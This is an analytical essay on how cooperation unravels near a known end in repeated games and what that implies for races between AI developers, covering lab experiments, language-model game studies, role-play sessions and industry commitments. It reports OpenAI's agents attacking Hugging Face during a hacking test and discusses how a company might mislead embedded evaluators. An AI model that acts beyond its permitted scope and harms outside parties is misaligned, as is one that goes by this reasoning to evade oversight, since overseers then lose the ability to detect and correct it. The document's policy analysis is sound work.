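The new experiment combined two lengths with two sets of payoffs. Each student played 20 or 30 games under one combination. The table's third column gives the probability that a rival must play grim trigger for grim trigger to do as well as constant defection. For a game of H rounds this is

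(P − S)/[(P − S) + H(R − P) − (T − P)].

| Payoffs (T, S) | Rounds | Trust needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −1.8 | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| 5, −1.8 | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| 9, −4.7 | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| 9, −4.7 | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

The games in the middle two rows test a common explanation, that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. The eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning as the four-round one, but Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that players need the same trust in each other to cooperate in both. Cooperation in round 1 did not differ significantly between them. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, while the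 loss from trusting a defector stays the same.

People also seem to expect the end to matter. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict what their partner would do. Their predictions were generally accurate, and they expected behavior to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games to see where the decline would lead. With the payoffs and length in the first row, cooperation in round 1 fell slowly and could still exceed 80 per cent after 1,000 games. Under the other three combinations, it soon dropped below 10 per cent. When they gave the simulated students from the first row the harsher payoffs of the third, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. The speed at which cooperation unraveled depended more on the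 payoffs than on differences in how people learn.

Reputation may have slowed the decline, but removing the most cooperative students from the simulations made only a limited difference. The first row also gives some support to Radner's idea that players ignore small gains, since many students there defected later than was best for them but lost little by waiting.

### Fixed and random endings

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that end at random with fixed games of the same average length, to separate the effect of a known end from the effect of a game's length. The fixed games had two or four rounds. The random games had a continuation probability of 1/2, which gives two rounds on average, or 3/4, which gives four. Each session had up to 60 participants, and no pair met in more than one game.

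People cooperated more in the first round when the game's ending was random than when it was fixed. In the last round of the fixed games, they cooperated about as rarely as in a single-round game, where the rate was 9 per cent. In the random games with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, people cooperated in 38 per cent of their choices. According to Embrey and colleagues' reanalysis, cooperation in the fixed four-round games fell from about a third of choices in the first game people played to about a fifth in the last.

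Dal Bó also tested the grim trigger threshold using two versions of the game. On the rescaled payoffs, the temptation was about 5.3 in the first and 4.7 in the second, so steady cooperation required a continuation probability of at least 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second. The actual probability was 0.5, so steady cooperation was theoretically possible only in the second. Both players cooperated in less than 3 per cent of outcomes in the first version and almost 19 per cent in the second, still a small minority. Preferences alone would not explain such a large response to a small change in payoffs.

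Experience strengthens this effect. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each participant played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined with practice and settled at a low level.

*The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings, one with a high probability of continuation and one with a low probability. The overall rate of cooperation did not differ significantly between them. This counts against the prediction that a known end destroys cooperation throughout the game. But it does not show that people ignore a known end, because cooperation could collapse in the last few rounds without changing the overall rate much.

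Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared different ways of ending repeated games in the lab. Even at the same discount rate, players defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected longer interactions. So people may not treat impatience and the risk of an ending as interchangeable.

### Twenty days with the same players

A laboratory session is too short to show whether unraveling eventually stops, but an online experiment in August 2015 ran for 20 weekdays. It began with 113 people from the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each day they played 20 ten-round games with changing, anonymous partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. The 94 who completed the experiment earned an average of about $107.

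On the first day, over 80 per cent of players cooperated in round 1. For about a week, defection spread from the last round to earlier ones, as in the shorter experiments. Then the decline in cooperation nearly stopped, and from day 7 the round in which players first defected did not change significantly from one day to the next. Cooperation also fell within each day but partly recovered overnight. In round 9, it was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before.

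The 94 players had divided into two groups. In at least 80 per cent of their games from day 7 on, 36 of them cooperated until their partner defected. The others usually cooperated at first and defected in one of the last few rounds. The steady cooperators kept cooperating even though they earned less than the others from the second day. In a survey afterwards, 38 players, including 33 of the 36, said they had deliberately cooperated until their partner defected. Some cited fairness or their partner's welfare, while others thought cooperation served their own interests in such a long experiment.

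A calculation shows why a minority of this size can halt the decline. Suppose a share α of the population never defects first, and every selfish player currently plans to defect in round m. A selfish player can get ahead of the others by defecting in round m − 1, or it can keep cooperating until round 10 unless its partner defects. Waiting earns 22 − 2m more against a steady cooperator and 4 less against a selfish player, so it is better when

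α(22 − 2m) > 4(1 − α).

If α is 40 per cent, this holds whenever m is below 8. Selfish players who had all moved their first defection to round 7 would do better to move it back to round 10 than to defect even earlier. In the experiment, the average round of their first defection settled at about 8.2.

Even if all the other selfish players defected from round 1, a selfish player would still benefit from waiting to defect as long as steady cooperators made up more than a tenth of the population. In the researchers' simulations, cooperation similarly unraveled to the first round when the share of steady cooperators was below about 10 per cent. When the share was 40 per cent, cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games, ten times as many as the experiment allowed.

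Three of Selten and Stoecker's students, or 9 per cent, cooperated on principle. That is below the corresponding threshold of about 12 per cent for that experiment's payoffs, so one would expect a continuing decline. The comparison is rough because the students played in groups of six and the three were not spread evenly among the others.

The long experiment suggests both that players learn to defect and that some remain willing to cooperate. Most players learned to exploit their partners by defecting earlier, but defection stopped moving earlier once they knew how many partners would still cooperate. A single session would have overstated that number, because more than 40 per cent of players appeared to be steady cooperators at first, and some of them gave up after being exploited repeatedly. Cooperation may also have been higher because players could guess that they would meet the same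 people again, even though they couldn't recognise them.

### When the stakes grow toward the end

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, the last round is usually worth no more than the first, but in the centipede game the stakes grow as play continues. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey started with two piles of money, 40 cents and 10 cents. Two players took turns choosing whether to take the larger pile or pass. Taking it ended the game and left the smaller pile for the other player, while passing doubled both piles. In the four-move version, the last player chose between taking $3.20 and passing to receive $1.60. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the 40 cents at once.

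Only 7 per cent of first players took the larger pile on the first move. The share rose to 38 per cent among players who reached the second move, 65 per cent at the third and 75 per cent at the fourth. When the stakes were four times as high, 15 per cent took it on the first move. In a six-move version, almost nobody took it on the first move.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained this with a form of the reputation model in which a small share of players are altruists who always pass. The quarter of players who passed on the last move fit this account, because they gave up money with no later move in which to recover it, but they could also have made a mistake.

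Embrey and colleagues point out that in the centipede game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the first betrayal ends play, so the rules force everyone to use a threshold strategy. Players do not first have to learn to stop switching between cooperation and defection.

This feature also makes the centipede game more like a contest that one side can win outright. But passing doubles the smaller pile too, so even a player who expects betrayal may gain by waiting. AI developers would face similar incentives only if delay improved the outcome for the loser as well as the winner.

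### From laboratory games to AI developers

In these experiments, cooperation unravels mostly over a series of games, as players see how one game ended and defect slightly earlier in the next. AI developers would reach a decisive final stage only once, so they could not learn from earlier ones in this way.

People's first games are a better guide to how AI developers would behave than the games of practised players. In the three experiments with ten-round games that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, between 36 and 61 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their first game, and between 14 and 22 per cent cooperated in the last round of that game. Even beginners saw that the last round was different. They generally didn't reason back from it to round 1, although a company or government with professional analysts might.

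Cooperating also costs participants little in laboratory experiments. Students in Embrey and colleagues' experiments earned between about $12 and $35 for an hour and a half. A student in Selten and Stoecker's experiment who refused to betray a cooperative partner in the last round gave up 0.85 German marks. These choices are weak evidence of whether a company's directors would give up a lasting advantage over every competitor, particularly if investors or a government expected them to take it.

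A prize could also prevent steady cooperators from halting the decline. In an example with the payoffs of the 20-day experiment, a prize worth V is awarded after round 10. Each player has a 50 per cent chance of winning it, but a player who defects before the other has a 70 per cent chance. If the other selfish players all defect from round 1, a selfish player who waits until round 10 to defect gains 18 against a steady cooperator but loses 2 + 0.2V against another selfish player. With 40 per cent steady cooperators, waiting is worthwhile only if V is below 50. Without a prize, it is worthwhile if more than 10 per cent of players are steady cooperators.

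Nearly all these experiments involve pairs, but several companies and at least two states are developing advanced AI. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) studied groups of different sizes playing endless games in continuous time. They kept the payoffs for joint cooperation, joint defection and acting alone the same in every group, so the minimum discount factor for cooperation did not change with group size. People still cooperated less in larger groups. Results from two-player games may therefore overstate how much cooperation a larger group of developers could sustain.

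Developers are also organisations rather than individuals, and they don't know when the last stage will come. Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past* describes an experiment in which teams played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length or the chance that it would continue. They changed partners twice, so their earlier games gave them an idea of how long the next might last. The teams apparently came to treat a game with no announced end as if it had one. Developers might likewise estimate a date for the final stage from past experience and begin to defect as it approaches.

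## Experiments that simulate an AI race

A player who hurries late in a race may be responding to the approaching end or only trying to catch up. Catching up is not a motive in an ordinary repeated game, where each round starts afresh and nobody can fall behind. Only a response to the approaching end could make cooperation unravel backward from the last round. Researchers cannot separate the two motives in most experiments that simulate an AI race, because players are not told which round is last.

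### Two companies and a hidden finish

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people played companies racing for technological supremacy. The researchers recruited 471 participants through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development, and could see each other's past choices, earnings and progress. The speeds and payoffs in each round matched those in Han's race. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. It earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe development earned 1 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

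The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But winners and tied players who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

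Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so the average length was nine rounds. Nobody knew in advance which round would be the last.

Each round is again a Deadlock, so only the risk of a setback can make mutual safety the better outcome. Over nine rounds, two players who are always Safe expect 9 from the rounds and 50 from the tie, or 59 each. Two who are always Unsafe expect 18 from the rounds and 50 from the tie, or 68 each, but they keep these payoffs only if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk is r, their overall expected payoff is 68(1 − r), which is less than 59 when r is above about 13 per cent.

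The next table gives the expected totals for players who stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

With these fixed strategies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between 13 and about 51 per cent. None of the three groups was in that range. At 10 per cent, both players gain by racing, and at 60 and 90 per cent the game is a stag hunt.

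Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes Unsafe tempting again. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step at little risk, so constant safety is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. The researchers compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. At the 90 per cent risk level, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy.

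### What the players responded to

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Players' appetite for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

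The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, so the findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory. Most clearly, players tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. This could be retaliation, or both players in some pairs may have been inclined to hurry from the start. When each pair was given its own baseline, the association was less than half as large as in a comparable analysis without pair baselines, and it fell just short of statistical significance.

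Falling behind had a less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had been Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a round in which both had been Unsafe, the same estimates imply that each step ahead raised the odds by about 23 per cent. The results suggest that falling behind makes a cautious player more likely to choose Unsafe, but not that it has this effect on everyone.

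The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people who like to hurry tend to end up in the lead. Comparing leaders with followers could therefore understate the pressure that followers feel.

### Testing for an end effect

The experiment could not detect unraveling from a known end, because players had no known last round from which to reason backward. It did allow a weaker test, since the game could not end before round 5, and each round from then on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. If this made players hurry, Unsafe play should have risen around round 5. The paper does not report choices round by round. Even if it showed such a rise, the researchers would have to compare players in the same position to attribute it to the possible ending, because by round 5 some players have had time to fall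 well behind.

Announcing the last round would turn the experiment into a direct test. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that both players have been Safe for eight rounds, and that they know round 9 is the last. A player who chooses Unsafe now has done so in one round out of nine, so the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent. The expected totals for the whole race are:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
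|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 59 | 9 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 99 | 54 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even at the highest risk in the experiment. A player who expected both to hurry in round 9 would also gain by hurrying in round 8, which would be worth 89 against a rival who was still Safe in that round, compared with 54 for waiting. Researchers could run this version beside one with a random ending and the same average length, as Dal Bó did with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If people who knew when the game would end were less safe in the early rounds, before anyone had fallen behind, that would be evidence of unraveling.

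The setback in this race also ruins only a winner who took risks, so a player can avoid it by losing. Losing would not protect a player from a disaster that hit both companies, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to one.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models in the same two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time.

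The patterns behind these averages differ greatly. Claude Opus 5 was Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. GPT-5 Nano was Unsafe 12 to 15 per cent of the time at every level of maximum risk. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical sequences of moves. The human players produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of just two.

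The models also did not know when the race would end, so their choices cannot show a last-round effect. Pham and colleagues tested how well five facts about the race, including the round number, predicted the next choice. For people, the round number accounted for 20 per cent of the predictive weight, compared with 48 per cent for the rival's last move. The weights do not show whether people were more or less likely to choose Unsafe in later rounds, and the predictions for people were only slightly better than chance.

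In races between three, four or five copies of a model, a player's position can mislead about why it chose Unsafe. With no instructions about its character, GPT-5 Nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described it as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when it was leading and 50 per cent when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because frequent Unsafe choices had put those players in the lead, not because leading made them reckless.

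A model may also fail to follow the game. In one test, another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent of cases and expected payoffs in 17 per cent. Such a model could keep cooperating near a known end simply because it could not do the calculation.

### Ten rounds with the end announced

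Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did tell the models how many rounds each game would last. He tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0). The prompt also listed everything that had happened so far and labelled the two choices with neutral letters, so the models could not simply pick the one that sounded kinder.

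The table shows how often three of the models cooperated. The figures combine results from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, such as one in which players contribute to a shared fund.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After rival cooperated | After rival defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 2% | 1% |

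Gemini 3 Pro showed a clear end effect. It cooperated in more than 54 per cent of cases in round 9 but in none in round 10. A reaction to its rivals could not explain such a sudden drop, because it generally cooperated 78 per cent of the time with a rival that had just cooperated.

The decline for Claude Opus 4.6, from nearly 100 per cent to 57, may be unrelated to the game ending. Some of its opponents defected from the start, and it usually answered defection with defection. If about 60 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, its usual responses alone would produce a cooperation rate of about 57 per cent in round 10. People typically cooperate in only 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness in their written reasoning even in round 10. He acknowledges, however, that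 they may not apply backward induction.

GPT-5 Nano defected in every round, as backward induction predicts, but a player that looked only at the current round would do the same. Telling these explanations apart would require having the model play the same game with no known end. GPT-5 Nano was the safest of the seven models in the race with a hidden finish, but the hidden finish, the different payoffs and the use of the words "safe" and "unsafe" could each explain the change.

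Affonso's design can detect a last-round effect but is much less suited to detecting unraveling. The larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger, usually once for each combination of game and opponent. Against tit for tat, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, so Gemini 3 Pro's late defection is what a good player would do. For cooperation to unravel, the opponent would have to foresee that defection and defect in round 9, and a fixed strategy cannot do that.

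The smaller models did play one another, so one of them could have anticipated another's last move. But the prompts covered only the current game, so the models could not learn from one game to defect earlier in the next. Cooperation gradually shrank among the students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment because they learned to do this.

### A model's choices and its maker's

Models from the same company differ too much for these results to rank how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would behave in a real race. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. There is no evidence that the companies' own willingness to cooperate changed in the same way.

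A short instruction can affect behavior more than the choice of model. In their prompts, Pham and colleagues gave the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A company's conduct in a race depends on its directors, investors, finances and government, and on what it knows about its rivals. None of these affects how a model answers a prompt about points. Companies train models mainly to be useful to customers, and a model loses nothing if it comes second. Pham and colleagues caution that the game leaves out regulation, communication, harm to others and uncertainty about what rivals can do. The experiments would be more relevant if a company let a model negotiate for it or decide when to abandon an agreement. Even then, the results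 would depend on the model version and instructions used.

### Role-playing the final stage

Role-play exercises resemble the situation of real companies and states more closely, but they are much less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. Teams play American and Chinese leaders and technology companies competing to build "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game. In each turn, every team commits to its actions before learning what the others have done, and can keep some of its actions secret. A facilitator then decides the results. Most groups included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

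A race between the companies usually developed. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams found it hard to agree to slow down, and deception was common when they did agree. Companies tended to side with their own country, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying the decisive system. Such an attack punishes the leading bloc before the final stage is over, as Katzke and Futerman predicted. It is also a reaction to being behind, and the effect of being behind can't be separated from the effect of the approaching end in these sessions.

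Several teams in the game often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. This is weak evidence against the assumption that a race must end with one side dominant, because the game's rules determine how fast each team can advance.

Cooperation might have failed in these sessions because players looked ahead to the final stage, but there are simpler explanations. The rules set conditions for victory, which encouraged teams to compete from the start. Sessions also averaged less than five hours, and players had little reason to protect their team's reputation after the session ended. To find out whether the final stage caused the early racing, the organisers would have to run similar sessions without one.

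The evidence also comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and are among the paper's authors. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators may have steered the stories. Their account is most useful as a source of possibilities that the simpler experiments exclude, such as secret projects, broken agreements and attacks by the side that expects to lose.

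## Commitments meant to hold through the last stage

Companies and governments have made or considered several commitments that might prevent a real race from leading to the deception and attacks that occurred in the Intelligence Rising sessions. These commitments would be tested most in the final stage, when no rival could punish a breach afterwards.

### Giving away part of the prize

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested that AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profit, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a policy proposal. The promise would apply only to profits larger than a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US corporate law permits such a promise. Companies have more reason to sign early, before they know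 which of them will have to pay.

A donation lowers the prize, V. Suppose V starts at 1,000, the final stage has a 5 per cent hazard per round and a betrayer's lead lasts five rounds. Steady restraint is then possible only if V is at most about 670, so the winner would have to give away about a third of the prize. If the lead never faded, the share would rise to about 82 per cent. Paying the losing developer instead of the public would halve these shares, to about 17 and 41 per cent, because it would also raise the loser's payoff.

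Sharing the prize protects cooperation only in the rounds before the final stage. In the final stage, a developer with the usual payoffs still gains 2 by hurrying, even if it will keep none of the prize. Sharing also depends on the winner paying after it has won. A court could enforce the clause against a company that had become very rich, but not against one that no government could control. And because the clause covers profits, it would not cover a prize that was mainly military or political power.

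OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said it capped shareholders' returns to reduce its incentive "to capture value without bound" and to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. When it restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. A cap costs investors little while returns above it are a remote prospect, but they have more reason to object as those returns become plausible.

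### Promising to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

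Keeping this promise would turn the final stage from a race into a joint project. The leader could finish its safety work without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would have to keep the promise when it was most tempted to break it. If OpenAI thought it had a 30 per cent chance of winning an open race for a prize worth 1,000, stopping would mean giving up an expected 300. A case-by-case agreement could make up for this by giving OpenAI at least 30 per cent of the prize, although OpenAI would then depend on the winner to hand over its share.

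OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and safe enough to deserve its help. The trigger is not especially remote. A forecaster who expected AGI in a median of 14 months, and assumed a constant hazard rate, would give it a 70 per cent chance of arriving within two years. OpenAI could accept such a forecast and still keep racing if it judged that the rival did not share its values.

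The status of the promise is now uncertain. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* that do not include it, and in June a policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) named those five as the ones that guide its work. OpenAI still displayed the Charter with this passage that month. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not mention the Charter or withdraw the promise. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That allows for cooperation near the end but does not commit OpenAI to stop competing.

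In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out a different aim, an industry in which many companies can succeed and no single one wins. In such an industry, V would be small and the final stage would be much less dangerous to cooperation. But a company's preference for this outcome does not reduce V. OpenAI added that developers must keep competing, commercially and nationally, while agreeing on common standards.

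### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way to keep punishment possible. They argued that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by secretly interfering with training and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres.

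This threat could still deter in the last stage because the punishment would come before the stage ended. How well it deters depends on how much worse off the sabotage leaves the offender. Suppose a state that races against a restrained rival gains 2 immediately and raises its chance of winning a prize of 1,000 by 0.2, for a total gain of 202. If sabotage only cancelled the lead, the state would still do better to race because it would lose nothing by trying. If sabotage gave the rival an equally large lead, racing could lower the state's chance of winning by as much as it could raise it. The threat would then deter the state if the sabotage had slightly more than an even chance of working. A larger prize would not change this much, because the state would have more to lose as well as more to gain.

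Several critics doubted that a state could meet even this requirement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear line that each side can see the other cross in time to act, and that the proposal lacked one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a state can be far less confident of stopping an AI project than of destroying a city. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required certainty or perfectly clear lines. On the numbers above, they are right that deterrence does not require certainty, but it would require more than a small chance of successful sabotage.

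Sabotage would also be hard to tell from an accident. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only about a week later that its own agents were probably responsible. If a rival's runaway agents attacked a government's data centres in a similar way, the government could mistake the attack for the start of a sabotage campaign and retaliate.

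### Evaluators inside the company

The threat of retaliation is stronger if rivals discover a betrayal sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed without waiting for anyone else to agree, and Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

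How quickly evaluators would have to expose a breach depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the final stage arrives at a constant hazard rate, with a median wait of 14 months and therefore an average wait of about 20. With the usual payoffs each month and no discounting, a developer that secretly breaks a restraint gains 2 a month until someone exposes the breach, then loses 2 a month until the final stage.

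Without a prize, restraint is worthwhile if evaluators expose a breach within 20 months on average. If there is a prize of 1,000, and a breach raises the developer's chance of winning by 0.2 for as long as it stays secret, evaluators would have to expose it within about 3.4 months on average. Casual oversight might be enough for an ordinary commercial race, but a contest for a large, lasting advantage needs much closer inspection.

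By mid-October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content.

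METR's staff do not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets.

A rival would need such technical details to judge how fast Anthropic was advancing, so the arrangement may be better at exposing a broken safety procedure than a secret increase in speed. Specific public promises about pace could make such an increase easier to expose, since METR could then report a breach without publishing the technical details behind it.

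Rivals also cannot rely fully on the evaluators, whose independence and resources are limited. Reuters reported before the October announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies also choose their own reviewers. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has a lower tier of access and needs approval to publish. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people could not audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies' commitments but judged that neither had given fully employee-like access, because both have intellectual property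 to protect.

In a final stage, Anthropic could end METR's access. But rivals would probably hear of it quickly, and an unexplained expulsion would warn them. A company planning to break its commitments would do better to keep the evaluators and mislead them, so the quality of their access matters more at that stage than the company's formal right to remove them.

In November, OpenAI took a different approach to the detection lag and decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI describes it as the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ, and wants to use it with other tests to set shared capability thresholds. The figures show rivals how quickly a company is advancing, which METR's reports may not. But they could also show a rival that it is about to lose, and prompt the kind of breakout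 discussed earlier. And because OpenAI reports the figures itself, rivals have to trust it not to leave out its latest model.

### Restraint with conditions

The hardest promise to keep in a close race is to hold back regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

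A company is more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to fall behind, so adding a condition to that effect can make the promise more credible. But the condition can also weaken other developers' incentive to cooperate. Under tit for tat, a developer can get its rival to hold back by holding back itself. A rival that wanted Anthropic to pause under its new condition would first have to let Anthropic get well ahead. In a close race, where the temptation to cut safety work is greatest, Anthropic would have no duty to pause.

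Anthropic proposed a condition closer to tit for tat in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for an international mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic wrote that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part and there were a credible way to show that they had slowed. Restraint would then depend on what rivals do rather than how far behind they are, though a single holdout could prevent it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, did not think the call was genuine.

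Both leading companies have since held back without waiting for everyone else. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. It also complained of having to make such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the same uncertainty a player in a stag hunt faces.

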